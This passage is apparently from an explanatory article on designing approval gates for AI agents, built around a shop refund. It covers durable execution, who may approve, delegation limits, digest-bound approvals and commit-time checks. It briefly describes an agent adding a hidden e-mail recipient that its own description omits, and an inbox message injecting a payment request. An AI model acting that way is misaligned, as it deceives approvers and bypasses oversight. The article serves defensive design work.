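step pay:
    if answer == "approve" and version(order=1042) == 7:
        refund(order=1042, amount=proposal.amount)
```

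Resuming now repeats only the "decide" step, which does nothing except pause. The "pay" step then reads the order's version again, as LangChain advises for outside facts after a long pause. If the order is at version 8, the approval is stale and the shop has to ask again. A crash after the payment but before LangGraph saves the step could still make "pay" run twice, so the gate's own record of the refund and an idempotency key have to prevent a second payment.

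LangChain also warns about some less obvious problems. If a builder wraps the pause in code that catches every error, that code also catches the pause, and LangGraph doesn't stop. If the next line then issued the refund, the money would go out without a decision. LangGraph matches answers to the pauses in a step by their order, so if the code skips a pause when the step reruns, LangGraph can apply the supervisor's answer about a voucher to the refund. If a step calls a smaller workflow that pauses, the calling step also restarts from the beginning.

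The builder chooses where and when LangGraph saves checkpoints. The code examples in LangChain's *Durable execution* keep them in memory, which is fine for a demonstration but would lose every pending refund at a restart. The guide describes three saving modes. In "exit" mode, LangGraph saves only when the run ends, fails or pauses for a person, so a crash after the supervisor's approval loses the record of everything since the pause, possibly including the payment. "Async" mode saves while the next step is running, with a small risk of losing a checkpoint. "Sync" mode saves before the next step starts, which adds a small delay that is worth it for refunds.

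LlamaIndex, another framework for building agents, also reruns an interrupted step from the top, but it has no built-in checkpointer, so the builder has to save snapshots during the run.

### Keeping a journal of completed steps

A journal is a record of each finished step and its result. After a pause or crash, the program still starts again from the top, but finished steps return their recorded results instead of running again. If every line of the faulty pseudocode were recorded as a step in the journal, the second pass would reuse the original $500 proposal and not send another e-mail.

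In Temporal, the supervisor's answer arrives as a message to the waiting process. While she decides, the program uses no computing power because it has handed its current task back to Temporal's server, according to Temporal's *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows*. If the program crashes during a task, Temporal detects this after 10 seconds by default and reschedules the task. The code then reruns with the original input, and Temporal matches each request against the journal instead of sending it out. Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration* lets an agent built with OpenAI's toolkit run this way, with the model's replies also recorded in the journal.

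For this to work, the code must make the same choices each time it runs. Vanlightly (2025) separates control flow, which must be deterministic, from side effects, which must be safe to repeat. A program that checks the clock to choose between a refund and a voucher may pick one before the pause and the other after it. Code Mode numbers its calls and stops with an error if a call differs from the recorded one in the same position. Cloudflare's other system, Workflows, identifies steps by name. A refund step with the current time in its name would look new on each rerun, so Workflows could pay the refund again.

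LangGraph has a journal too. LangChain's *Functional API overview* describes a programming style in which the whole program restarts after a pause, but finished "tasks" return their saved results. A task that had started but not finished may run again, because the journal has no result for it.

A journal can also give the rerun outdated data. If the program read version 7 of order 1042 before the pause, the rerun gets version 7 from the journal even when the record is now at version 8. Without a journal, the rerun reads version 8 and may build a proposal that the supervisor never saw. In Temporal, the shop can add a step that reads the order again after the pause. In Code Mode, the approved call executes as soon as the rerun reaches it, so the version check belongs in the connector or the payment service.

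A journal is safer for waits of hours or days because it protects the builder from more mistakes. A checkpoint system with one effect in each step is nearly as safe, since its finished steps don't run again either. Journals have size limits, which matter more for long conversations than for a single refund. Temporal caps the record of one run at 51,200 events or 50 MB (*Workflow Execution limits*), and Code Mode fails a run if any value it must replay exceeds a million characters.

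### What the frameworks document

| System | What it saves | How long it can wait | How it resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The state between steps, under a thread identifier | Indefinitely | The application supplies the answer and the same identifier; the paused step reruns from its start |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Approvals, tool inputs, application data and usage, in a state object that the builder must store | As long as the builder keeps the saved state | The builder loads the state, records the decisions and runs the original agent, which continues from the pause |
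| Temporal | A journal of events, including step results and timers | Hours, days or indefinitely | A message delivers the decision; after a crash, the code replays against the journal |
| Cloudflare Workflows | The result of each finished step | 24 hours by default, at most 365 days per wait | An event delivers the decision; finished steps return their saved results |
| Cloudflare Code Mode | The program, its calls, their arguments and usually their results | Until an expiry time that the builder sets | Approval reruns the same program, with recorded results for finished calls |

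Cloudflare's guide to approval patterns gives "months or years" as the typical wait in Workflows. Cloudflare's *Events and parameters* gives a limit of 365 days for a single wait for an event, so anything longer would probably need a second wait. The 24-hour default is more likely to cause problems for a shop, since a refund proposed on Friday evening would time out before Monday.

An approval doesn't always take effect immediately, either. Cloudflare lets millions of runs wait at once without counting them against the limit on active runs. But if the account is at that limit when the supervisor answers, her run joins a queue. The order may change while the run is queued, which is another reason to check its version just before paying. Workflows also deletes the saved state of a finished run after seven days by default on its paid plan, so the shop should keep its own record of who approved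 what.

### One branch or the whole run

The builder must also decide whether sibling actions, such as a message to the customer, wait along with the refund.

OpenAI's toolkit pauses the run only at the end of the turn, so other actions in that turn can go ahead if they don't need approval. It returns all the calls that need approval together, but the supervisor can decide some and leave the rest for later. If she approves the message but leaves the refund for later, the customer can get a message about a refund she hasn't approved when the run resumes.

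LangGraph runs parallel steps together in rounds. According to an earlier version of LangChain's guide, several steps in a round can pause, and the application can then answer them all at once by identifier. By then, a step in the same round that doesn't pause may already have sent something. Cloudflare's Code Mode stops the whole program at the first call that needs approval. Cloudflare tells builders to make calls one after another, because parallel calls may arrive in a different order on the rerun. Refusing an action in Code Mode ends the run but doesn't undo earlier actions, such as a message the program sent before it requested a refund.

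Pausing one branch lets unrelated work continue, while pausing the whole run prevents actions that depend on an approval nobody has given. The shop can get both benefits by giving each complaint its own run. While the refund on order 1042 waits for the supervisor's approval, only the run for that complaint pauses, and work for other customers continues.

The gate should check every call in a turn before any of them starts, because pausing can't recall a message that has already gone out. If any call must wait for approval, only look-ups go ahead. The shop can send its fixed acknowledgement before the agent proposes anything, so the customer gets a reply even while the supervisor is at lunch. The message about the refund should include the payment service's reference number, which the program doesn't have until the $500 has been paid.

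## Who may approve

The gate should accept an approval of the refund for order 1042 only if it has verified who the approver is, that person may approve refunds of this size, and someone else proposed the refund. The most serious actions also need a second approver. The gate has to check these conditions when it receives the decision. Hiding the Approve button from junior staff isn't enough, because anyone who knows the address the button uses can send the same request without it.

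### Identifying the approver

An approval gate is pointless if the agent can approve its own proposals. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway with separate interfaces for proposing and approving actions. The agent can submit a draft of an action and look up its status, while people list, approve and reject drafts through an administration interface. This separation is easy to lose. If a shop e-mails its supervisor a link that approves a refund, an agent with access to her mailbox can open the link. An agent that controls her browser can press the approve button while she is logged in.

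The shop can ask the approver for fresh proof that she is present, such as a touch on a hardware security key, at least for larger sums. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a payment protocol by the company ChainIT in which a finance director logs in at the level of assurance the policy requires. The system then looks up her authority in the current version of the company's rules. This look-up is needed as well as the login because a supervisor who moved to the warehouse last month may still have a working password.

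Shared logins undo most of this. If three supervisors use one account called "refunds", nobody can tell which of them approved the $500. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency NIST, permits shared accounts only under conditions that the organisation has set, because of the lack of accountability.

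### Separating proposer and approver

*ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that AI agents rely on, has a strict version of this rule. In its governed mode, nobody can publish a version they wrote, even if they have reviewer rights. The API that changes a document's status enforces this, so a faulty or altered user interface can't bypass it.

The rule is harder to apply when an agent makes the proposal. Suppose a supervisor tells the agent to refund her brother's order and then approves the refund. The record lists the agent as proposer and the supervisor as approver, so the rule appears to be met, but the supervisor made both decisions. The gate should therefore record who asked for the refund and treat that person as the proposer. In the broken parcel example, the customer asked for the refund, so the supervisor may decide whether to approve it.

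Granting authority needs the same separation. In *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend and improve themselves, an agent can issue permissions to the agents it starts but never to itself. Similarly, a manager who can change the shop's refund limits shouldn't be able to raise his own limit.

### Limits by type and amount

A limit needs to specify a type of action, a maximum for each action and a total for a period. *Provable Compliance* (2026), another ChainIT protocol, gives the example of a purchasing agent that may pay for approved cloud services, up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. A payment of $3,800 passes if it keeps the month's total within $25,000.

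Running totals can fail when two decisions arrive together. Suppose the supervisor has $600 left for the week and approves two $500 refunds in two browser tabs. If the gate reads the total for both before it records either, both pass. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that spend money, prevents this by checking the total and reserving the amount in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

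*AESP* is less strict about overlapping limits, because a payment passes if any one of an agent's spending policies allows it. That is convenient for separate suppliers with separate budgets. But if the shop adds a generous policy for a busy weekend and forgets to remove it, the usual limit stops having any effect. When two limits cover the same refund, requiring the refund to satisfy both is safer.

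### Requiring two people

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is a strict form of dual control. When an American Minuteman missile crew receives a launch order, both officers compare its code with a sealed one from a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one lock. They then turn two keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew elsewhere must do the same before the missiles launch.

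Banks use the milder maker-checker rule, in which one employee enters a transaction and another confirms it. An AI agent can weaken this arrangement without anyone noticing. If the agent takes over the maker's job, the payment still has a maker and a checker, but only one person has looked at it. A shop that wants two people to consider a payment needs two approvers besides the agent. That would be excessive for a $500 payment, but reasonable for refunds above the manager's limit or for changes to the gate itself.

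Requiring two approvers also makes delays more likely. If each approver answers within an hour 80% of the time, independently of the other, both members of a fixed pair will do so only 64% of the time. Accepting approval from any two of three people raises this to about 90%, but it also means that three different pairs could collude instead of one. Amazon Web Services offers approval teams of this kind and lets the customer set how many members must agree.

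The approvals must also concern the same payment. *Provable Compliance* therefore requires both to refer to the same digest, a fingerprint computed from the payment's details, before the payment is released. A digital wallet may require several servers to sign before money moves, but their signatures don't show that two officers agreed. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026) separates this technical threshold from the organisation's own approval rule, because the servers' operators may have no authority to approve the payment, and the officers who have it may hold no keys.

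### How two approvals fail

Two approvers can collude. NIST suggests rotating the duty, which means a dishonest approver can't count on always having the same partner. Rotation helps less in a team with only two approvers.

One person can also supply both approvals. The missile designers prevented this by placing the keys too far apart for one person to turn both, but software can only tell accounts apart. A supervisor with a second account or a colleague's password can give both approvals. The gate should check that the accounts belong to different people and require the fresh proof of presence described above from each.

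The most ordinary failure is probably a second signature that has become a formality. Suppose each approver misses a share $q$ of the bad refunds, and the second approver simply follows the first in a share $r$ of cases. The pair then misses

$$q\,[\,r + (1-r)\,q\,].$$

If each reviewer misses 10% of bad refunds ($q$ = 10%) and the two review independently, only 1% get through. If the second approver copies the first decision half the time, 5.5% get through. If both also read less carefully because somebody else is checking, and $q$ rises to 20%, 12% get through, which is worse than the 10% one careful supervisor would miss. These numbers are invented, but they show why a second approval adds little by itself. The second approver should decide without seeing the first decision. The US Air Force's rule for critical weapons also requires each person to be able to detect a wrong step by the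 other.

Even two approvers who do their job perfectly check only what their procedure covers. A missile crew confirms that a launch order is authentic, but no second person has to agree with the president's decision to give it. Similarly, if a shop manager can order two supervisors to approve a refund, their approvals may reflect only the manager's decision.

### Emergencies

Strict rules can do harm when nobody with authority is available. NIST advises organisations to consider this risk before they require two approvers for actions that may be urgent for public or environmental safety. Its catalogue describes an *audited override*, which lets defined roles bypass an automated control under defined conditions, such as a threat to human life or an event that endangers a critical mission.

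A refund rarely qualifies, but suppose a fault on a Saturday night charges 300 customers twice, and the manager can't be reached. The shop could let the engineer on duty release the duplicate charges under these rules:

- The engineer logs in personally and gives a reason.
- The override covers only refunds of duplicate charges, up to a fixed total, and ends after two hours.
- The gate notifies the manager and finance staff immediately.
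- Someone who took no part reviews every payment on the next working day.

The log should show these payments as overrides, separately from ordinary approvals. If overrides happen every weekend, the shop has set its limits badly or needs another approver on duty. Refusing an action or stopping the agent shouldn't require an override or a second person. Any member of staff who sees something wrong should be able to stop the agent, because a mistaken stop usually causes only some delay.

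### Lending authority

Approvers go on holiday, and somebody has to stand in for them. The stand-in can receive no more authority than the lender has, and can pass on only the same or less. *DelegateGuard* (2026) writes this as a condition on a parent grant $G_p$ and the child grant $G_c$ made from it:

$$\text{operations}(G_c) \subseteq \text{operations}(G_p), \qquad \text{depth}(G_c) < \text{depth}(G_p).$$

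A child grant may permit only operations that its parent permits, and similar conditions apply to the purpose, the types of data and the places where results may go. A grant's depth is the number of further times its authority can be passed on. The depth falls each time, and authority cannot be passed on from a grant of depth zero.

At the invented shop, the supervisor is away, and the manager may approve up to $5,000 of refunds a week. On Monday at 9:00 he lends a deputy $1,000 of this for one week, for refunds only and with a depth of zero. The gate takes the $1,000 off his own limit, which leaves him $4,000. The deputy then tries to approve four refunds:

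| When | Refund | Who asked for it | Left of the loan | Does the approval count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | $500, order 1042 | Customer, through the agent | $1,000 | Yes, and $500 remains |
| Wednesday | $700, order 1057 | Customer, through the agent | $500 | No, it exceeds what remains |
| Thursday | $300, order 1063 | The deputy | $500 | No, she can't approve her own proposal |
| Next Monday, 10:00 | $200, order 1071 | Customer, through the agent | Nothing, the loan has ended | No, it is an hour too late |

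The three refunds whose approvals failed stay pending until the manager decides. The loan has to state whether its $1,000 limit applies to each refund or to their total. Had it applied to each refund, the deputy could have approved Wednesday's $700 refund and any number of others like it.

Taking the $1,000 off the manager's own limit also matters, because otherwise he could lend $1,000 to each of six deputies. Each loan would be smaller than his $5,000 limit, but together they would total $6,000. A rule that compares each child with its parent, as *DelegateGuard*'s does, doesn't catch this by itself.

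### Tracing authority back to a person

The gate must also be able to trace the deputy's authority back to the manager, and from him to the shop rule that gives him authority for $5,000. *SentinelAgent* (2026) requires every chain of delegation to start with a human user. Each link contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the previous one, so replacing an earlier link causes a visible mismatch. In *AgentCap* (2026), each party signs the authority it passes on. The verifier works back from the last link to the first, checking that each signature is valid and that the authority has not grown or been withdrawn, without relying on an earlier finding that the chain was valid.

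*Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that a complete record is not enough. An extension to OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program act for a user, can record who acted for whom through several steps, but it doesn't calculate how far the authority should shrink at each step. At the shop, a flawless record could show that the manager lent the deputy authority to approve up to $1,000 and that the deputy then approved $3,000.

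Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, trace how a limit gets lost between agents:

1. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. One message contains text asking for a payment.
3. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the limit to reading.
4. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays.

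The tool could have rejected the request if the user's read-only limit had been sent with it. Surapani and colleagues find that recent proposals agree on keeping the chain, narrowing it at each step, tying it to a task and leaving evidence. They caution that this is an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

Narrowing also can't fix a first grant that was too wide. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), some systems may rely on a model to select the permissions that fit a task, and cryptography then prevents later steps from adding more. If the model selects "all refunds" for a task that needed only one, every signature in the chain will still be valid. For large loans, the shop could use a type of delegation, described in *Overlaying Governance* (2026), that is valid only if several people authorise it.

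### Signed mandates

In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) proposes putting an agent's authority into a document modelled on the civil-law contract of mandate, under which one person acts for another. The person or organisation giving the authority signs the whole document, called a *mandate*. It identifies both the signer and the agent, including the agent's key and model version. It also sets a period of validity, conditions such as the time of day, and whether the agent may issue narrower mandates to other agents.

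The core of a mandate is a list of grants. Each grant names a tool, restricts its arguments, and may cap the rate or the total. It also assigns one of three classes: "auto" lets the call through, "confirm" requires a person to confirm it, and "forbid" blocks it. These correspond to "allow", "hold" and "forbid" in the shop's own table of actions. An agent that delegates its authority can't change "confirm" to "auto".

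A proxy between the agent and its tools checks every call against the mandate, without using a language model, and logs the result. The tools accept connections only from the proxy. When a call needs confirmation, the approver sees it next to the clause that requires her decision. The principal can ratify a blocked or escalated action afterwards by adding a signed record that leaves the original entry in place.

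As Racioppi writes it, the decision rule lets a permission override a prohibition. The proxy permits a call if any matching grant is "auto", requires a person's approval if any is "confirm", and otherwise denies the call. Suppose one grant makes all refunds under $50 automatic while another forbids refunds to an account that did not pay for the order. A $40 refund to a thief's account matches both, so the proxy permits it. Checking prohibitions first, as Huang and Zhou do, would fix this.

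The mandate also has no field for who may confirm. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) records this in its format for proposed payments, along with the checker's independence. A shop using mandates would need to add both. Racioppi says the system is still under construction and has no measured results. The open design questions include how caps combine with delegation, which is the problem of the six deputies.

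### What law and standards require

The EU's AI Act does not require a person to approve every action of an AI agent. The European Commission's *Article 14* (text as of 27 July 2026) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. The oversight measures must fit the system's risk and autonomy. An approval gate can provide part of this oversight, but people still need a way to stop the system. The shop's refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk.

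The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The article requires them to confirm only the identification, not whatever the organisation does next. According to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two may come from the same organisation and may include the system's operator. There is a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the requirement doesn't apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

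None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

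SP 800-53 is more specific about approvers but leaves each organisation to set the thresholds. Its control on *separation of duties*, AC-5, requires an organisation to identify the duties that different people must hold and to set access rights to match. The people who administer access should not also administer the audit, so whoever sets the shop's refund limits shouldn't control the log of overrides. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists AC-5 in the catalogue's baselines for moderate-impact and high-impact systems. *Dual authorisation*, AC-3(2), requires two authorised people to approve the commands or actions that the organisation chooses. NIST's latest release, of August 2025, lists no changes to either control.

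NIST also plans versions of the catalogue for single agents and for groups of agents. The October update of *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* offered only an outline for predictive systems. Its title follows a September 2026 order that federal agencies write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence". The existing controls already apply to agents to some extent, because they cover both users and processes acting on their behalf.

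## Tying the approval to the exact action

Even when the right supervisor has approved the refund on order 1042, the shop can pay out money she never agreed to. The payment service may send $550 instead of the $500 she saw, or a colleague may have refunded $200 by telephone since then, making her approval stale. Comparing the payment with her approval catches only the wrong amount. To catch the telephone refund, the gate must also recheck the order.

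### Seventeen repaired flaws

Both kinds of mistake occur in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories, the notices in which vendors describe a flaw and its repair, for OpenClaw, Cursor and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories. Each advisory had to name a repaired version, an approval or similar permission, and a lasting effect outside what that permission covered. The rules excluded command-parsing errors, forged approvals, approvals that an agent gave itself, and actions that ran without any approval. Santos-Grueiro also left out four more advisories that were open to dispute.

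In 12 of the 17 cases, the product executed something the approval had never covered, even though nothing changed between the approval and the execution. One product's approval prompt omitted some of a command's arguments. In another case, a person approved a command on one machine and the product ran it on a different one. In a third, a person chose "always allow" for one exact command, and the stored permission then let the same program run with other arguments.

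In the other five, the approval was still accepted after the facts had changed. For example, someone approved running a script, and the product ran the file after its contents had changed. It also carried out a queued action even though the operator had tightened the policy in the meantime.

These advisories can't show how common such flaws are, and 13 of them concern one product, OpenClaw. Santos-Grueiro sorted them alone, although a language model applying the same rules agreed on 18 of 21 decisions about what to include. The repairs are more useful to a builder than the counts. Each repair checks a single fact, such as the arguments, the machine or the script's contents, so a repaired product may still fail to check another. Tying the approval to the whole action from the start is safer.

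### A precedent in payments

European payment law ties a customer's approval of a remote payment to the amount and the payee. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires the payment provider to make the customer aware of both and to make the confirmation code specific to them. The chapter containing the article, *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, calls this *dynamic linking*. The provider may accept the code only for the amount and payee the customer originally agreed to, so the code no longer works if someone changes the account number after the customer has received it.

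In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) apply the same idea to AI agents. They argue that an approval should commit to exactly the action that executes. Two facts are enough for most bank transfers, but an agent's action usually has more, and the approval has to cover them all. A refund also has an order number, and an e-mail has a text, attachments and perhaps a hidden recipient.

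### From proposal to digest

The gate can tie the approval to the action in four steps:

1. It writes the full action in a standard form.
2. It builds the approver's screen from that form.
3. It stores a digest of the form with her decision.
4. Just before execution, it computes the digest of the request it is about to send and compares the two.

For the refund, the standard form might be:

```
{"account":"card used for order 1042","amount_cents":50000,"currency":"USD","id":"refund-1042","operation":"refund","order":1042,"order_version":7}
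```

A standard form is necessary because the same refund can arrive in many spellings. The agent may list the fields in a different order, write 500 or 500.00, or leave out the currency because the tool assumes dollars. A digest of the raw request would be different each time, and the gate would reject harmless variations. Kodathala and colleagues use RFC 8785, a published standard that fixes the order of the fields, the spacing and the way numbers are written. They then compute the digest $h$ of the action $\Delta$ with SHA-256, a widely used hash function:

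$$h = \text{SHA-256}(\text{standard form of } \Delta).$$

If anyone changes 50000 to 55000, the digest changes completely.

RFC 8785 doesn't supply defaults, such as dollars when the currency is missing. The gate has to fill them in before the supervisor sees the action, because if a tool adds one later, the payment will include a detail she didn't approve. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control system for agents that fills in defaults and also translates different words for the same operation into one, so requests to "deploy" and to "release" a service to production get the same digest. The system discards the agent's reasons for the action, since they don't affect what happens.

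Merging too much is dangerous because two different actions could then share one digest. Bindschaedler and colleagues have some evidence from the related question of when a workflow may reuse an old decision because a new case has the same standard form. They replayed 271,035 recorded cases from code review, translation and writing assistance.

For code review, the standard form included the whole change and the test results. Only 0.9% of cases matched an earlier one, and roughly 4% of the reused decisions differed from the reviewer's own. For writing assistance, the form included the preceding text and the type of prompt, but not the suggestion the writer was judging. There, 72% of cases matched, and about 38% of the reused decisions differed from the writer's own. Some of these differences may come from people being inconsistent, but a form that omits the thing under review is unlikely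 to reproduce their decisions well. The shop's form should merge only different spellings of the same refund. It should also include the refund's own identifier, so that a second $500 refund on the same order needs its own approval.

### What the approver sees

A digest covers what the gate stored, which may differ from what the supervisor read. If her screen shows a summary written by the agent, she approves the summary, but the digest records her approval of the stored action. Signing the digest with a passkey on her phone doesn't solve this, because the passkey doesn't display the action and she still depends on what the page shows her.

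The gate's own code should generate the approval screen from the action's standard form and show every field that affects the outcome. Two different actions should never look the same on the screen. The agent's explanation can appear in a separate box labelled as the agent's, because it may help the supervisor understand the complaint.

In one test by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent that was supposed to e-mail a report to the user's boss added a hidden recipient. The agent's description of the action mentioned only the boss, while the gate's description listed both addresses. All 15 language models acting as approvers approved the e-mail when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the gate's. Across all the tests, the models caught 30% of bad actions with the agent's descriptions and 98% with the gate's. They also refused 16% of harmless actions that resembled bad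 ones, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material.

No people took part in these experiments, so the figures don't predict how well a busy supervisor would do. Regardless of the figures, a supervisor can't object to a recipient who isn't shown on the screen.

### Executing what she approved

The gate should run its final comparison on the request as it will reach the payment company, because later code might still change the amount in an earlier copy. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway avoids most of this problem by executing the stored action, so the agent has no opportunity to submit the arguments again after the approval.

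Kodathala and colleagues were able to measure how tightly an approval was tied to an action in eight agent runtimes. In four of them, other code or a saved history could change what executed after the approval.

Supervisors will sometimes want to change a proposal, say from $500 to $400. The *Guarded Commits* design by Bindschaedler and colleagues then stores separate digests of the original proposal, the edit and the result. Only the result may execute. The record shows that the agent asked for $500 and the supervisor allowed $400, and any later change invalidates the approval.

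### Checking the facts again

None of this catches the telephone refund, because the stored form will always record order 1042 at version 7, whatever later happens to the order. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives a similar example, in which someone approves the payment of invoice 4711 and the business then blocks the vendor. The payment is still the approved one, but in the system the paper describes, the change in the vendor's status invalidates the approval.

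Santos-Grueiro sets out what has to be true at the commit point and calls it *commit-time authorisation*. It has five parts:

| Part | What the gate checks | For the refund on order 1042 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone entitled to do so has allowed this effect, and the permission is still live | The supervisor's approval has not expired and nobody has withdrawn it |
| Premise | The facts behind the decision still hold | The order is still at version 7 |
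| Dependency | Everything that had to happen first has happened | The fraud check on the complaint has finished |
| Binding | The request is the one that the permission covers | The digests match |
| Eligibility | This run may still act | Nobody has cancelled the run for this complaint |

Every action needs a grant and a binding. The shop's policy decides which of the other three apply, and the gate doesn't check facts that the policy doesn't mention. For example, if nobody lists the vendor's status as a premise, the gate will allow payment to a blocked vendor. The gate must also get its information from the services responsible for it, such as the order database. The agent may pass along an approval's identifier, but the gate doesn't accept the agent's claim that the order hasn't changed.

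### Two half-valid approvals

Programming these five checks as separate questions can fail when a refund has more than one approval. One approval might be live while a different one matches the current version, so both checks would pass even if no single approval meets both conditions.

Suppose the supervisor approves the $500 refund on Monday, when the order is at version 7. The colleague then refunds $200 by telephone, which raises the order to version 8. On Tuesday the manager, who hasn't heard about Monday's approval, also approves the $500 refund. An hour later he notices the $200 refund and withdraws his approval.

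| | Monday's approval (supervisor) | Tuesday's approval (manager) |
|---|---|---|
| Order's version at the time | 7 | 8 |
| Still live? | Yes | No |
| Matches the order as it stands? | No | Yes |

If a gate checks separately whether an approval is live and whether an approval matches version 8, Monday's approval passes the first check and Tuesday's passes the second, so the gate pays $500. But the supervisor never saw version 8, and the only person who did has withdrawn his approval. Santos-Grueiro calls this mistake *evidence pooling*.

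The difference lies in the order of two words in the rule. If $\text{ok}(J, s)$ means that part $s$ of approval $J$ passes its check, the faulty gate requires

$$\forall s\ \exists J:\ \text{ok}(J, s),$$

which means that for every part, some approval passes. The correct rule is

$$\exists J\ \forall s:\ \text{ok}(J, s),$$

which means that a single approval passes on every part. Had the manager left his approval in place, it would have been enough by itself, and Monday's stale approval wouldn't have mattered.

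When different services sign statements about different parts, Santos-Grueiro has each service include the approval's identifier, and the gate rejects statements whose identifiers don't match. In a test with LangChain's tools, the gate refused a pooled approval when this check was on and let the change through when it was off. Santos-Grueiro found pooling only in cases constructed for the purpose, and none of the 17 advisories describes it. A small shop can prevent it with little work by storing the order's version in the same database row as the approval and requiring a single row to pass every test.

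### Checking and writing in one step

Even a correct check can come too early. Suppose the gate reads order 1042, finds version 7, and passes the check. Ten milliseconds later, the telephone refund goes through and the order moves to version 8. Ten milliseconds after that, the gate sends the $500, bringing the customer's total refund to $700.

Checking later makes this window smaller but doesn't close it. Santos-Grueiro ran the same cases on three small test services. A separate check just before the write missed all three changes that came after the check. When the service performed the check and the write as one locked operation, it refused every unauthorised effect and still completed all 12 authorised ones. Programmers call such an operation *atomic*, meaning nothing else can happen in the middle of it.

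At the shop, the gate can do this in the database:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT version FROM orders WHERE id = 1042 FOR UPDATE;
-- cancel unless the version is 7
UPDATE actions SET state = 'executing'
WHERE id = 'refund-1042' AND state = 'approved'
  AND order_version = 7 AND digest = :digest_of_request;
-- cancel unless exactly one row changed
COMMIT;
-- now send the payment request
```

`FOR UPDATE` locks the order, so the telephone refund must wait until the gate finishes. The second command checks the approval, the version and the digest in a single row, and marks the refund as executing only if all three are correct.

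The payment company's system isn't part of the shop's database, so the money moves slightly later. To prevent a second refund during that delay, the software that handles telephone refunds must take the same lock and refuse a refund on any order that already has one executing. If approvals and orders are in separate services, no single database lock can cover both, so a short-lived reservation has to connect them.

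### Approved work that waits in a queue

Long waits make stale approvals much more likely. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, using DSH, an agent prototype from DeepSeek that can run several sessions at once. One session read a protected file and queued a change to it for approval. A second session then got approval for its own change and wrote newer content to the file. When the first session's approval took effect, DSH checked the actor, the file, the operation and whether the permission was still valid. It didn't check whether the file had changed, so it overwrote the newer content.

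That was a single live run, which shows that the failure can happen but says nothing about how often. Zhang and colleagues then scripted 300 cases to compare dispatch with and without a version check:

- In 160 cases, someone had changed the file since the approval. Without the check, all 160 writes destroyed newer work. With it, none did.
- In 40 cases, the file was unchanged, and all 40 writes went ahead either way.
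- In 100 cases, the file had changed but someone had approved the write again for the new version. All 100 went ahead.

Blocking all 160 outdated writes is what the rule should do if it is programmed correctly. The 140 successful writes matter just as much, because a gate that refused everything would also have blocked the 160. In a further 4,000 simulated episodes with varying delays, the version without the check undid newer work 1,502 times. The version with the check never did, and it never refused a valid write.

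A time limit on approvals can't replace the version check, because any limit long enough to accept approvals from supervisors who take their time would also let through a colleague's quick edit.

### What happens after "yes"

In some systems, the approver's "yes" releases the action. In others, the gate re-evaluates the action with the approval as one of its inputs.

LangChain's approval function belongs to the first group, according to Santos-Grueiro. It matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in a list and then runs the calls. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, runs every pending action once the user confirms. Neither rechecks the policy or the outside facts. In 23 test runs with LangChain, Santos-Grueiro changed the approval or the record while a write was waiting. LangChain carried out all 28 affected writes. The model could not intervene because it gets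 no turn between approval and execution. In matching runs, a commit-time check placed in front of the tools refused all 28.

OpenAI's Agents SDK is somewhat stricter. Before running a tool, it looks up a decision tied to that particular call and to a fingerprint of its arguments. This catches a changed amount but not a changed order.

Fatmi's Faramesh instead treats a person's approval as one input to a new decision. It can permit, defer or deny a proposed action. A deferred action waits for a person to approve it. Faramesh then adds the approval to the system's state and evaluates the action again from the beginning. If a shop has lowered its refund limit since asking for approval of a refund, Faramesh may now deny the refund even though the person approved it.

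How much this protects depends on what the system's state includes. An order's version, for example, can be checked only if the state includes it. In Fatmi's tests, none of the listed attempts to get around the gate succeeded, but the reported coverage of 0.9993 would mean, by Fatmi's own definition, that about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without valid permission. Fatmi attributes this discrepancy to injected faults and deliberately malformed requests.

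*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar "hold" in PunkGo, a program that keeps a tamper-evident record of what agents do on a person's own computer. When someone approves a held action, PunkGo resubmits it through the entire procedure. Two markers prevent PunkGo from holding the action again or deducting it twice from the agent's budget. All other steps run as usual, including checks that the agent is still active and has permission, either of which may have changed during the wait.

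Reusing the normal procedure in this way is a good idea because a separate path for approved actions might omit a check. But PunkGo itself would make a poor gate for refunds because it records actions and doesn't carry them out. An agent submits a command together with its output and exit code, so the command has already run by the time PunkGo can hold the action. The shop would have to run the same procedure before making the payment.

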